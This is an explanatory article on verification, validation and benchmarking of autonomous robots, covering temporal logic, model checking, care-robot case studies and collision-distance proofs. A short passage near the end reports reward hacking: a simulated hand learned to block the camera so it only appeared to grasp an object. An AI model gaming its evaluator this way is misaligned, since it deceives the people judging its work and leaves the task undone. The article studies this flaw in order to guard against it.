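# Verification, Validation and Benchmarking of Autonomous Robots

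## What do verification, validation and benchmarking mean for a robot?

Verification, validation and benchmarking are ways to gather evidence about an autonomous robot, a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each step. Verification checks whether the robot meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished robot serve the intended use and the people affected. Benchmarking compares robots on common tasks. Engineers use all three on robots for warehouses, mines, hospitals and homes, and the same robot can do well on one and poorly on another.

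### The terms

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough that anyone can judge whether a given behaviour meets it. "When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls for emergency support within two minutes" is a specification, because a clock and a call log can show whether the robot met it. "The robot should look after its user" is too vague to be one. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time, so that a program can check whether a behaviour meets them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of about thirty specialists, describes how many specifications consist of an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption states how the robot's surroundings will behave, and the guarantee states how the robot will behave as long as the assumption holds.

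Barry Boehm gave the usual distinction between verification and validation in 1984. Verification means asking "Are we building the product right?" and validation means asking "Are we building the right product?" The current edition of the IEEE standard, IEEE 1012-2024, describes them as processes for determining whether the output of each development stage meets the requirements for that stage, and whether the finished product "satisfies its intended use and user needs" (IEEE, 2025). Engineers therefore repeat verification for the design, the code and the assembled machine, each time against that stage's requirements. The standard covers both hardware and software, and its demands vary with the integrity level, a grade of how much depends on the system working properly.

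Dixon's 2020 talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots* applied Boehm's questions to robots and used them to classify the available methods. It classed formal verification (mathematical proof about a model of the robot) and testing in simulation as verification, and trials with users as validation. It correctly classed physical testing as both. A trial in a kitchen is verification if the engineer is timing the robot against a written requirement, and validation if the engineer wants to know whether the person in the kitchen has any use for what the robot does.

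Usage varies a good deal between fields, and even among robotics papers. An older IEEE glossary defined validation as evaluating software against its specified requirements, which is close to what most engineers now mean by verification. People who build simulations use "validation" for checking that a simulation resembles the real world closely enough for its purpose. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back to tune a program, without involving users. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) uses "path validation" for calculating the probability that a robot completes a planned route. By IEEE's newer wording, that calculation belongs with verification, because it compares a plan with a stated requirement without assessing whether the requirement was a good one.

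A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, conditions and scoring rules used to compare robots or control programs. Farrell and colleagues describe one, the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises in a simulated warehouse. Participants control a floor robot, a robot hung from a gantry, and four automated vehicles to collect parts into kits and assemble products. Because the benchmark compares robots with each other, the best-scoring robot may still perform poorly. A score can serve as a pass or a fail only if someone sets a threshold and can justify it.

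### The parts of a robot

Most autonomous robots have four parts that an engineer can examine separately, and no single method suits all four. Sensors and the software that interprets them use images, sounds and distances to infer what is happening around the robot, for example that a person is lying on the floor. Decision-making software chooses how to respond. Motion control turns that choice into wheel speeds and joint angles. The fourth part is the hardware, which includes the motors, gripper, battery and frame.

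A robot's decision-making is the part best suited to exhaustive checking. Dixon's example is the Care-O-bot, a domestic robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire, which had 31 default behaviours, each with a priority. In one of them, the robot goes to the living room to report that the fridge door has been open for more than thirty seconds. Such behaviours produce a finite number of situations, so model checking, which automatically explores every state a model can reach, can cover them all. However, the number of states grows explosively as the model becomes more detailed. Dixon and her collaborators simplified the timing to keep the model manageable, and they left out low-level movement.

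Motion control involves quantities that vary continuously, so engineers cannot check every possible situation one by one. Instead, they use control theory to prove, for example, that an arm settles at its target and does not keep swinging past it. According to *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (2021), such proofs depend on a mathematical model of surroundings that may be poorly known, and engineers cannot be sure how wrong the model is.

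Sensing is harder still. A neural network, a program that has learned from examples, often interprets the sensor data, so there is no written rule to inspect for what a fallen person looks like from a camera at waist height. Farrell and colleagues list perception among the things that existing specification languages fail to capture. Testers can measure error rates over many examples, but they may miss rare cases. It is also possible to prove properties of neural networks, but the proofs take a lot of computation because the networks are large.

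Hardware wears out. A worn tyre slips, and radiation can gradually degrade a sensor. Engineers look for such faults by physical testing, but a test on a new machine is weak evidence about an old one.

A fault in one part of a robot can also stop a correct part from doing its job. Dixon describes a task in which BERT 2, an upper-body humanoid robot, hands an object to a person who is helping it assemble a table. The robot should let go only if three sensor readings indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is taking its weight. An engineer could prove that the software never releases the object unless all three readings are positive, but the readings are sometimes wrong, so the robot may still drop the object. The proof relies on an assumption about the sensors, and someone else has to find out how often that assumption is true. Farrell and colleagues give the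 example of a planetary rover with four subsystems, each verified in a way that suits it, with assumptions and guarantees linking one to the next. They consider it an open question how to combine proofs and test results into one overall degree of confidence.

### The ALMI robot

Homes are demanding places for robots, and the University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* project is a well-documented example. Its proof-of-concept assistant is intended for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. The assistant is a TIAGo, a mobile manipulator (a wheeled base with an arm) made by PAL Robotics.

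*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the two jobs that the project chose together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and giving reminders of the steps, such as boiling the water before adding the pasta. It also calls for emergency support if it detects a fire or the user lying on the floor. Later research on the robot's ethical requirements suggested that it should also announce mealtimes, hold the announcement back if the user is busy, and check after a fall whether the user agrees to the emergency call.

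To do any of this, the robot has to move around. Stefanakos (2026) explains in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* that the robot estimates where the person is about to walk and plans a route that balances distance against risk. If the person is in the way, the robot can take another route, ask the person to move aside, or wait.

### Three gaps

Evidence about such a robot can fall short in three ways. The specification may not state what people want, its model may not match the real machine, and the conditions the robot meets in use may differ from those in which engineers tested it.

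People want things that they cannot state exactly, such as respect for the user's autonomy. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users look for something the robot can detect that can stand in for autonomy, in this case whether the user agrees to a call for help. This stand-in is precise, but in some situations it does not match the value it represents. Validation addresses this mismatch, which verification cannot do because it takes the specification as given.

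Route planning for ALMI illustrates the gap between model and machine. Hamilton and colleagues represented a five-room home as a graph of 30 points joined by lines. Each line had a risk level, which determined the probabilities that the robot would get across, stay put for the moment, or suffer a failure that ended the mission. A model checker calculated the robot's chance of reaching its goal. In one example, a person's predicted path cut that chance from 97% to 40% on the route the robot would otherwise have taken, and a detour restored it to about 96%.

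These figures describe the graph. The model leaves out what the robot does at each point, such as recognising a packet of pasta and picking it up, so the 96% would be the same even if the gripper dropped every packet. Verification covers these actions only when it includes testing the built robot against the same requirements. Farrell and colleagues report that trials of a robotic arm for removing space debris, run on a physical testbed, exposed hardware limitations behind requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

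The York team then ran missions with a real TIAGo in a home-like setting. Stefanakos reports that the robot moved between rooms, fetched objects and stayed safe even when the person didn't follow the predicted path, because its onboard sensors still detected obstacles. His account is good evidence that the system can work, but he gives no counts, so it is weak evidence of how often the system works.

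The third gap, between tested conditions and real ones, can appear even when the robot doesn't change. Hamilton and colleagues varied only the unpredictability of the person in the home, simulating about 25,000 patrol missions at each of eleven levels. The robot completed 99.82% of its missions with a fully predictable person and 88.54% with a fully unpredictable one. The failure rate rose more than sixtyfold, from under 0.2% to over 11%, in the same rooms and with the same program. These failures were not necessarily accidents, because a mission also failed if the robot stood waiting for ten steps in a row. The completion rate with the predictable person alone would have been a poor guide to how the robot performs with less predictable people.

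Engineers deal with this partly by stating limits. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a robot's makers intend it to work and for which their evidence holds. For a robot like ALMI's, it might specify one floor, one user with mild impairments and a certain amount of clutter. Farrell and colleagues regard such limits as reasonable engineering and often what makes a deployment safe and certifiable. They also observe that household robots affect children and pets as well as the adults who bought them, and that a change in the surroundings can invalidate earlier results. A home can easily fall outside the stated domain when someone moves the furniture or grandchildren visit. Stefanakos lists tests with several people at once as future work.

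Validation also addresses this last gap when it involves trials with the intended users in the intended setting. Benchmarking helps in a more limited way. Every robot faces the same conditions, so their scores can be compared, and varying those conditions also shows how quickly performance drops. However, the scores apply only to the conditions the organisers chose. Farrell and colleagues list the step from benchmark environments to industrial deployment as an open problem for the warehouse competition.

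### Passing one check and failing another

A robot can pass verification and fail validation, and Calinescu and colleagues give an example from ALMI. They use SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements as a trigger, a response and exceptions. One draft rule required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless the person did not assent, in which case the robot must not call in that time. The exception protects the user's autonomy, but it also applies if she falls and loses consciousness. She cannot assent, so the robot does not call. A proof that the robot always follows this rule would be sound, but the robot would still fail to get her help when she most needs it.

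To fix this, Calinescu and colleagues suggest barring the call only when the person is responsive and still does not assent. The robot then needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person answers.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which the rule is right for the case but the robot breaks it. The engineers of one candidate design had inadvertently given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. She agrees to a call, but it comes after the four-minute limit.

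A cooking benchmark might rank robots by how many ingredients they deliver and how fast. No user falls during the benchmark, so a robot that is slow to abandon a task loses no points, and it could well finish ahead of more cautious robots that keep stopping to check on the user. The same robot would fail verification, because its emergency call comes too late, and validation, because it keeps fetching ingredients when a user has fallen and needs help.

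## How is a robot's required behaviour written down?

Engineers usually start from a sentence in ordinary language and turn it into a formula that a program can evaluate, most often in temporal logic. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers that apply mathematical methods to robots. Of these, 90 stated the required properties in temporal logic and 21 in a probabilistic version of it.

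### From a sentence to a formula

One rule for the ALMI robot is that it must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. To formalise this rule, an engineer first identifies its atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at any given moment. The two here are *alarm* (the smoke alarm goes off) and *call* (the robot calls emergency support). The robot's behaviour is then a sequence of moments, each with its own set of true propositions, and a formula specifies which sequences are acceptable.

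Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define them over a sequence of steps:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
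- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.

The formula "alarm → call", where the arrow means "if … then", would require the call at the very instant of the alarm. Putting F in front of *call* lets it come later, and putting G around the whole formula makes the rule apply at every step of the robot's working life:

G (alarm → F call)

A call the following Tuesday would satisfy this formula, because linear temporal logic deals with order and has no notion of minutes. Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to the operators. With time in minutes, the rule becomes:

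G (alarm → F≤2 call)

At every moment, if the alarm goes off, then at some point in the next two minutes the robot calls.

The engineer still has to decide what the propositions mean. If the siren sounds for ten minutes and *alarm* is true throughout, the formula requires a call within two minutes of every moment in that period, so the robot has to keep phoning until the siren stops. If *alarm* is true only at the moment the siren starts, one call is enough. The language for SLEEC rules avoids this problem by separating events, which are instantaneous, from measures, which supply a current value on request (*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, 2026). The engineer must also decide whether *call* becomes true when the robot dials or when somebody answers.

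The logic doesn't determine what the deadline should be, either. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking such rules, has an almost identical smoke-alarm rule with a limit of 300 seconds. Both versions are equally precise, and deciding which one suits a kitchen fire is a task for validation.

### Safety, liveness and probability

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rover that must not collide with an obstacle, which is written in temporal logic as G (not collision). A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For example, a packet of pasta must eventually be delivered (F delivered), or a robot must keep returning to the kitchen (GF kitchen).

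A finite log can show that a robot violated a safety property, because it records the collision, but it can't show that the robot violated a liveness property, because the robot might still deliver the pasta after the log ends. If the rule has a deadline, a finite log can also show that the robot failed to act. The timed alarm rule is violated once two minutes have passed without a call, so it is technically a safety property even though it requires the robot to act. This is a good practical reason to put deadlines in specifications wherever people can agree on them.

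Robots need both kinds of properties, because a robot that never leaves its charger avoids collisions with people but also never delivers a meal.

Neither kind allows for equipment that sometimes fails. A phone connection can drop, and a formula that demands a call after every alarm is false of any robot that could ever miss one. Probabilistic temporal logics therefore let the engineer state a minimum probability. The position of the probability in the formula makes a large difference:

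G (alarm → P≥0.99 (F≤2 call))

P≥0.99 (G (alarm → F≤2 call))

The phrase "99% reliable" could mean either formula. The upper one requires at least a 99% chance of a timely call after each alarm. The lower one requires at least a 99% chance that the robot never misses a call in its working life. A robot with exactly a 99% chance of a timely call after each alarm satisfies the upper formula, but its chance of making every call on time over 100 independent alarms is only about 37%.

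### Measuring how well a robot meets a formula

Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, so a recorded behaviour gets a number, called the robustness value, as well as a yes or no. The value is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin by which it does so.

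Take the requirement "stay at least 0.5 m from a person". Suppose the robot measures distances of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives margins of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 m. For "always", the robustness value is the smallest margin, because the requirement is only as safe as its worst moment:

min(0.7, 0.3, 0.1) = +0.1 m

A fourth reading of 0.4 m would lower the value to −0.1 m, a violation by ten centimetres. The value of "eventually" is the largest margin, the value of "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values, and "not" reverses the sign. These rules let a program calculate the value of a long formula from its parts. A program can also search in simulation for behaviour that makes the value negative.

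The number records only the worst moment, so a robot that comes within 0.4 m for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for hours. It also doesn't capture what happened between measurements, and a person walking at one metre per second covers the remaining 0.1 m in a tenth of a second. A sensor error of 0.15 m would be enough to make the number's sign unreliable. When a formula combines distance with speed, "and" compares metres with metres per second, so somebody has to choose a scale for each.

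The alarm rule concerns delay, so its margin should be measured in time rather than distance. Tumova and colleagues distinguish spatial robustness from temporal robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. A robot that calls after 90 seconds has 30 seconds to spare.

More expressive logics make verification harder. Tumova and colleagues note that verification problems are generally decidable for linear temporal logic, meaning an algorithm can always settle them, but generally undecidable for signal temporal logic. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that can express time limits but not continuous quantities.

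### Tools for writing specifications

Formulas are easy to get wrong. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, start from the request that a robot visit the kitchen and the office. The speaker may or may not care about the order. If the kitchen has to come first, an expert might write:

F (kitchen and F office)

This requires the robot to visit the kitchen and later the office. It still lets the robot go to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. To exclude that, the engineer has to add "(not office) U kitchen", which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen.

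Menghi and colleagues collected 245 requirements from robotics papers and used them to build a catalogue of 22 patterns, each with a description, examples and a ready-made formula. The alarm rule without its deadline matches their "delayed reaction" pattern. Related patterns cover a reaction at the same instant and one at the next step, so an engineer using the catalogue has to choose which kind of reaction is required.

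They then tried the catalogue on 436 requirements from existing robot projects, with two of the researchers independently judging each one. They could express 370 (85%) with the patterns. Of these, 102 were ambiguous to at least one of the two researchers. In another 156 cases, both thought the wording was clear but chose different combinations of patterns, and they agreed on only 112. Some of the differing combinations may be equivalent, but two people can evidently both find a requirement clear and still interpret it differently.

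Engineers can also write requirements in structured English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, places NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) midway between free prose and full formalisation because it automatically translates structured sentences into temporal logic. SLEEC rules work in a similar way. A carer can read the published ALMI rule "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes" without training.

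Language models can now translate unrestricted English into temporal logic, with mixed reliability. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.0% right on instructions for a mobile robot, 97.2% on commands for a mine rover, and 74.0% on sentences that needed more deeply nested formulas. Their own translator, which is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, scored 80.0%, 95.4% and 66.3% on the same three sets. It builds a formula by choosing among permitted options, so its output is always grammatical but can still have the wrong meaning. Even Claude mistranslated about 17 of the 599 rover commands, and some of the rover's commands involve explosives.

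Having a person check the formula may not be much of a safeguard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether specifications in signal temporal logic guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. To win, the team had to avoid its opponents, a safety property, and bring back the flag, a liveness property. Participants chose among three answers (valid, impossible to satisfy, or satisfiable in a way that could lose) and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to judge specifications valid, and were wrong more often than right on those that permitted a loss. Showing the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no detectable difference, and people were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

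Most participants had little background in formal methods, and familiarity helped somewhat, so the result is weaker evidence about specialists. It is more worrying for validation, where the people who know what the robot should do are often carers and users. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed that people could easily interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

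### Contracts between components

Engineers have to break a rule for the whole robot into rules for its parts. They can do this with assume-guarantee contracts, which give each component its own assumption and guarantee.

Suppose the alarm detector guarantees to report a siren within 10 seconds, assuming that its microphone works. The decision software assumes that the report arrives and guarantees to request a call within 20 seconds. The phone software assumes a working connection and guarantees to place the call within 60 seconds. Together they take at most 90 seconds, which is within the two-minute limit. Three teams can verify these components separately, and if one team later replaces its component, the others need not repeat their work as long as the replacement meets the same contract.

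The weak point is the assumptions about the outside world, as with the sensor readings in BERT 2's handover task. If the fire cuts the internet connection, the phone software's assumption is false, so the software satisfies its contract without calling anybody.

### How specifications go wrong

Two requirements can each be sensible but contradict each other. A robot that must always stay at least 0.5 m from people cannot also place a packet of pasta in the user's hand. Software can search for a behaviour that satisfies every formula and report a contradiction if there is none. Whether a robot can meet its requirements can also depend on the building. Menghi and colleagues combined their patterns into ten missions and tried each in 12 randomly generated buildings, and a planner found a way to carry out the mission in only 25 of the 120 cases. Ethical rules can also conflict, sometimes only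 in rare circumstances.

In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, which is called **vacuous truth**. A robot with its smoke detector unplugged therefore always satisfies the alarm rule, and a model checker will report success on any model in which the alarm never sounds. Engineers can guard against this by checking that the model contains behaviours in which the alarm does sound. They can also replace *call* with something impossible and run the check again. If the formula still holds, the original result did not depend on whether the robot calls.

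**Omitted situations.** ALMI's draft rule about falls left out the case of an unconscious user, who cannot agree to a call. The tool in *LEGOS-SLEEC* looks for such gaps by checking whether a robot could obey every rule and still do something undesirable. It also checks whether the rules make some desired behaviour impossible. As Calinescu and colleagues explain, people have to list these behaviours before running the checks, so the tool misses any outcome that nobody thought of.

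A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how serious an omission can be. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and covered the driving system in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

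The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Streetsblog (2019), the software did not identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. It kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it failed to predict her path correctly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. Human supervision also failed that night. The police determined that the operator behind the wheel had been watching a television programme.

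The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software was not designed to account for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Even a correct proof that the car always gave way to pedestrians at crosswalks would have had no bearing on her death.

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score to improve, and the score is usually a proxy for what its developers want. Luckcuck lists "reward hacking" among the hazards of machine learning, because a robot may raise a badly specified score through unsafe actions. In a well-known example from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements of short video clips. In one task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, and the people judging the clips rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object.

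The alarm formula has a loophole of this kind. A robot that phones emergency support every two minutes satisfies G (alarm → F≤2 call), since a call always follows any alarm in time. Training the robot on that formula alone would not discourage unnecessary calls, so its developers would also need a rule that forbids calls when there has been no alarm, fall or other emergency.

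## Can a robot's decisions and movements be proved correct?

Engineers can prove that a mathematical model of a robot meets its specification. They mostly use model checking for decisions, which involve choosing among a limited number of options. For movement, where speed and distance vary continuously, they can use theorem proving, in which a person builds a mathematical proof with the help of a program.

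### Model checking on a small example

Suppose a care robot fetches ingredients and must phone for help when the smoke alarm sounds. A very simple model needs two variables, the robot's activity (idle, fetching or calling) and the alarm's status (silent or sounding). A state is one combination of these values, so the model has six states. A transition is a step the model permits from one state to the next.

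| State | Robot | Alarm | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | idle | silent | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | fetching | silent | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | idle | sounding | 5 |
| 4 | fetching | sounding | 3, 4 |
| 5 | calling | sounding | 1 |
| 6 | calling | silent | 1 |

From state 2, the robot may finish its trip, carry on, or still be fetching when the alarm starts. The model does not specify which happens, so the model checker must consider all three. The property to check is the alarm rule without its deadline, G (alarm → F call).

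The checker starts at state 1 and follows every transition. It reaches states 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and then nothing new. No path leads to state 6, so the robot never calls while the alarm is silent.

Next, the checker searches for a run that breaks the rule, one in which the alarm sounds and no call ever follows. Such a run would have to stay in states 3 and 4 forever. Because there are finitely many states, an endless run must repeat some of them, so the checker looks for a loop. State 4 leads back to itself, so the checker reports the path 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 and so on as a counterexample. On this path, the alarm sounds during a trip and the robot never stops fetching.

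If real trips always end, the engineer can add that assumption to rule out the counterexample. The property will then hold, but the robot might still call ten minutes late. A better fix is to make state 4 lead only to state 5, so that the robot drops its task and calls. A second search then finds no counterexample, which proves that the property holds in the model, because the search covers every possible run, including the endless ones.

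SPIN, a widely used model checker, does the same for much larger models. As *Reverse Engineering of Middleware for Verification of Robot Control Architectures* (2014) explains, SPIN checks every order in which the actions of parallel processes can interleave. It also converts the temporal formula into a small automaton, which it runs alongside the model. The search either proves that the undesirable behaviour is impossible or produces a counterexample.

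### Too many states

Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. Twenty of them give 1,048,576 states, and thirty give more than a billion. Positions also multiply the total. On the 30-point map of the ALMI home, a robot and a person can occupy 900 combinations of points. With twenty yes-or-no variables, that makes about 944 million states.

The usual response is abstraction, which means leaving out detail that doesn't affect the property being proved. A timer that counts an hour in seconds has 3,601 values, but a model might need only five (0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes).

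An abstraction, or simplified model, must include everything the real robot can do, even if it also includes things the robot can't do. A proof about such a model also holds for the robot's program, though the checker will occasionally raise a false alarm by finding a counterexample that could never happen. If the model leaves out something that can happen, the proof may be worthless for the real robot.

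Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a behaviour is. Suppose each step of the original, faulty robot lasts 30 seconds, and on a fetching trip the robot has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Two minutes is four steps, and starting the call takes one, so the robot must finish the trip within three steps to call in time. The probability of this is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, well below a 99% requirement.

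Some tools leave the probability as a symbol *p* and return a formula, here 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The engineer can then see that *p* must be at least 0.785 to reach 99%. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) draws on such tools for a robot that helps a person dress. The results are only as accurate as the input probabilities, which are often guesses for a new robot.

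Statistical model checking runs the model many times at random and counts how often the property holds, instead of exploring every state. By a standard bound, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many states the model has. The result is an estimate, not a proof, and a failure that occurs once in a million runs would probably not appear. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) cites the method's use on transport robots in an industrial plant. The paper also notes that most formal verification in robotics concerns the robot's internal workings, with much less attention to the people around it.

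### The Care-O-bot home assistant

The Care-O-bot studies show how much the model of those people matters. Each of the robot's 31 default rules pairs a condition with actions, such as lowering the tray if it is raised and empty.

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015), Webster, Dixon and colleagues rewrote these rules in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. They chose it because its constructs closely resemble the robot's rules, which reduced the risk of translation errors. Existing software then translated the Brahms model into SPIN's input language.

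Their first model covers an afternoon and evening in the house. Each hour, the resident does one of six things, such as watching television, sending the robot to the kitchen or doing nothing. The researchers checked four properties:

- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has sat on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet offered to watch too, it eventually comes and offers.
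- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

SPIN found no errors. Three of the four checks explored 302,160 states, and each took about ten seconds on a laptop.

A real person does more than six activities, so the team improved the model with data that 59 sensors recorded while someone lived in the house for about four and a half days. A model that replayed the log exactly was too large for SPIN, so they could check only the first 21 hours. They then let the model's resident choose freely among 26 activities. Finally, because people do several things at once, they used 133 combinations of activities, which increased the model to as many as 4.6 million states and the checking time to about 14 minutes per property. All four properties held in every version.

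These proofs cover less than they might appear to. Webster and colleagues assumed the sensors were always right. The medicine property concerns a value in the robot's memory, so it would hold even if the loudspeaker were broken and the resident heard no reminder. The researchers describe the four properties as a small subset of the requirements, enough for a proof of concept.

Much of the same team also built a different model of the same robot in *The fridge door is open*, where Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand for another model checker, NuSMV. This time they included the rules' priorities and the settings that decide whether a more urgent behaviour can interrupt one already running. They also let the sensors change freely, so the doorbell could ring at any moment, whereas in an early version of the Brahms model it never rang.

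The new model had only 130,593 reachable states, but the researchers could no longer prove any of the properties they had proved in the early Brahms model. Of the seven properties they checked, three were true and four were false. One of the false properties was that the robot eventually reaches the kitchen when the resident sends it there. The trip has priority 40, and the robot can abandon it for higher-priority tasks such as the fridge-door alert (60) or answering the doorbell (70).

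They expected all four failures, and none is obviously a fault in the robot. Answering the door before going to the kitchen is sensible. The counterexamples occur only if more urgent events keep taking precedence, and an engineer could reasonably rule that out by assuming that the doorbell doesn't ring forever. Some cases need more thought. For example, the medicine reminder has priority 50 and is interruptible, so the fridge door takes precedence over it. Whether that order is right is a question for validation, and it arose only because the model included priorities.

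### Checking the program that makes the choices

In both Care-O-bot studies, the team checked a translation of the rules, and a translation can contain mistakes. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) avoids this step by exploring the executions of the decision-making program itself. It works on rational-agent programs, which represent the robot's decisions explicitly as beliefs (what the program records as true), goals, and plans for achieving them. Engineers can therefore state properties about the reasons for an action as well as the action. For a care robot, one such property is that whenever the program has the belief that the alarm is sounding, it eventually tries to call for help.

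The program still needs input from the outside world, which the tool cannot contain, so engineers replace the sensors with an abstract environment that can supply any combination of beliefs at any time. For example, the alarm may start while the robot is fetching pasta, stop a moment later, or sound just as the user falls. If the program makes an acceptable choice in every case, the proof doesn't depend on predicting how people behave. Some combinations are impossible, such as a door that is both open and shut, and they can produce false counterexamples. Engineers then have to add assumptions to exclude them, but those assumptions may also exclude something that can happen.

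The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists studies that applied AJPF to a rescue robot, a satellite and a pilotless aircraft. It also lists a study aimed at certifying pilotless aircraft, which combined AJPF with SPIN.

Leaving the world abstract limits the conclusion. AJPF can establish that the robot always tries to call when it has registered an alarm, but not that the microphone picks up the alarm or that the call connects. This division is reasonable because, if the robot fails to call, investigators can at least tell whether it made a bad choice or had bad information.

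### Proving that a robot stops in time

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses theorem proving to verify movement. Its model combines the robot's control program with the differential equations of its motion. The model uses symbols instead of numbers for speed, braking power and reaction time, so one proof covers all their values.

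The central question is how far the robot must be from an obstacle to accelerate safely. Let *v* be its speed, *A* its maximum acceleration, *b* its guaranteed braking deceleration, and *ε* the longest time between decisions. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at *A* for time *ε* before braking.

While accelerating, it covers

vε + Aε²/2

and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed to a standstill takes a further

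(v + Aε)²/(2b).

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

which is exactly the condition in the paper. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, the result is

0.5 + 2 × (0.00125 + 0.05) = 0.6025 m.

Mitsch and colleagues give 0.61 m for this case, the same figure rounded up.

The derivation above covers a single decision on a straight line. To cover endless driving, the proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted action can break. The invariant is that the distance to the obstacle always exceeds the current braking distance, v²/(2b). Standing still preserves it, and so does braking, because the distance to the obstacle shrinks no faster than the braking distance. Accelerating preserves it because the robot may accelerate only when the longer distance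 is available. The invariant therefore holds after any number of decisions. The researchers extended the argument to curved paths and checked it with the theorem prover KeYmaera. About 85% of the proof steps were automatic, but people had to supply the crucial invariants.

The proof for moving obstacles, such as people, assumes only that they never exceed some top speed *V*. The robot in the example needs up to 1.10 seconds to stop, measured from the moment of its decision. Someone walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.10 m in that time, so the safe distance rises from 0.61 m for a stationary obstacle to about 1.70 m. The paper's table of examples still lists 0.61 m. All five distances in that table match the ones for stationary obstacles, so this is probably a copying error. The formula and its proof are sound, but an engineer who relied on the table would leave over a metre too little space.

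Even 1.70 m guarantees only passive safety, which means that the robot is stationary if a collision happens. A robot could satisfy this by stopping directly in front of a person who is walking too fast to avoid it, which is poor protection for a frail user. Passive friendly safety also requires room for the other party to stop. If the person takes half a second to react and can slow down at 1 m/s², the required distance grows by a metre, to 2.70 m.

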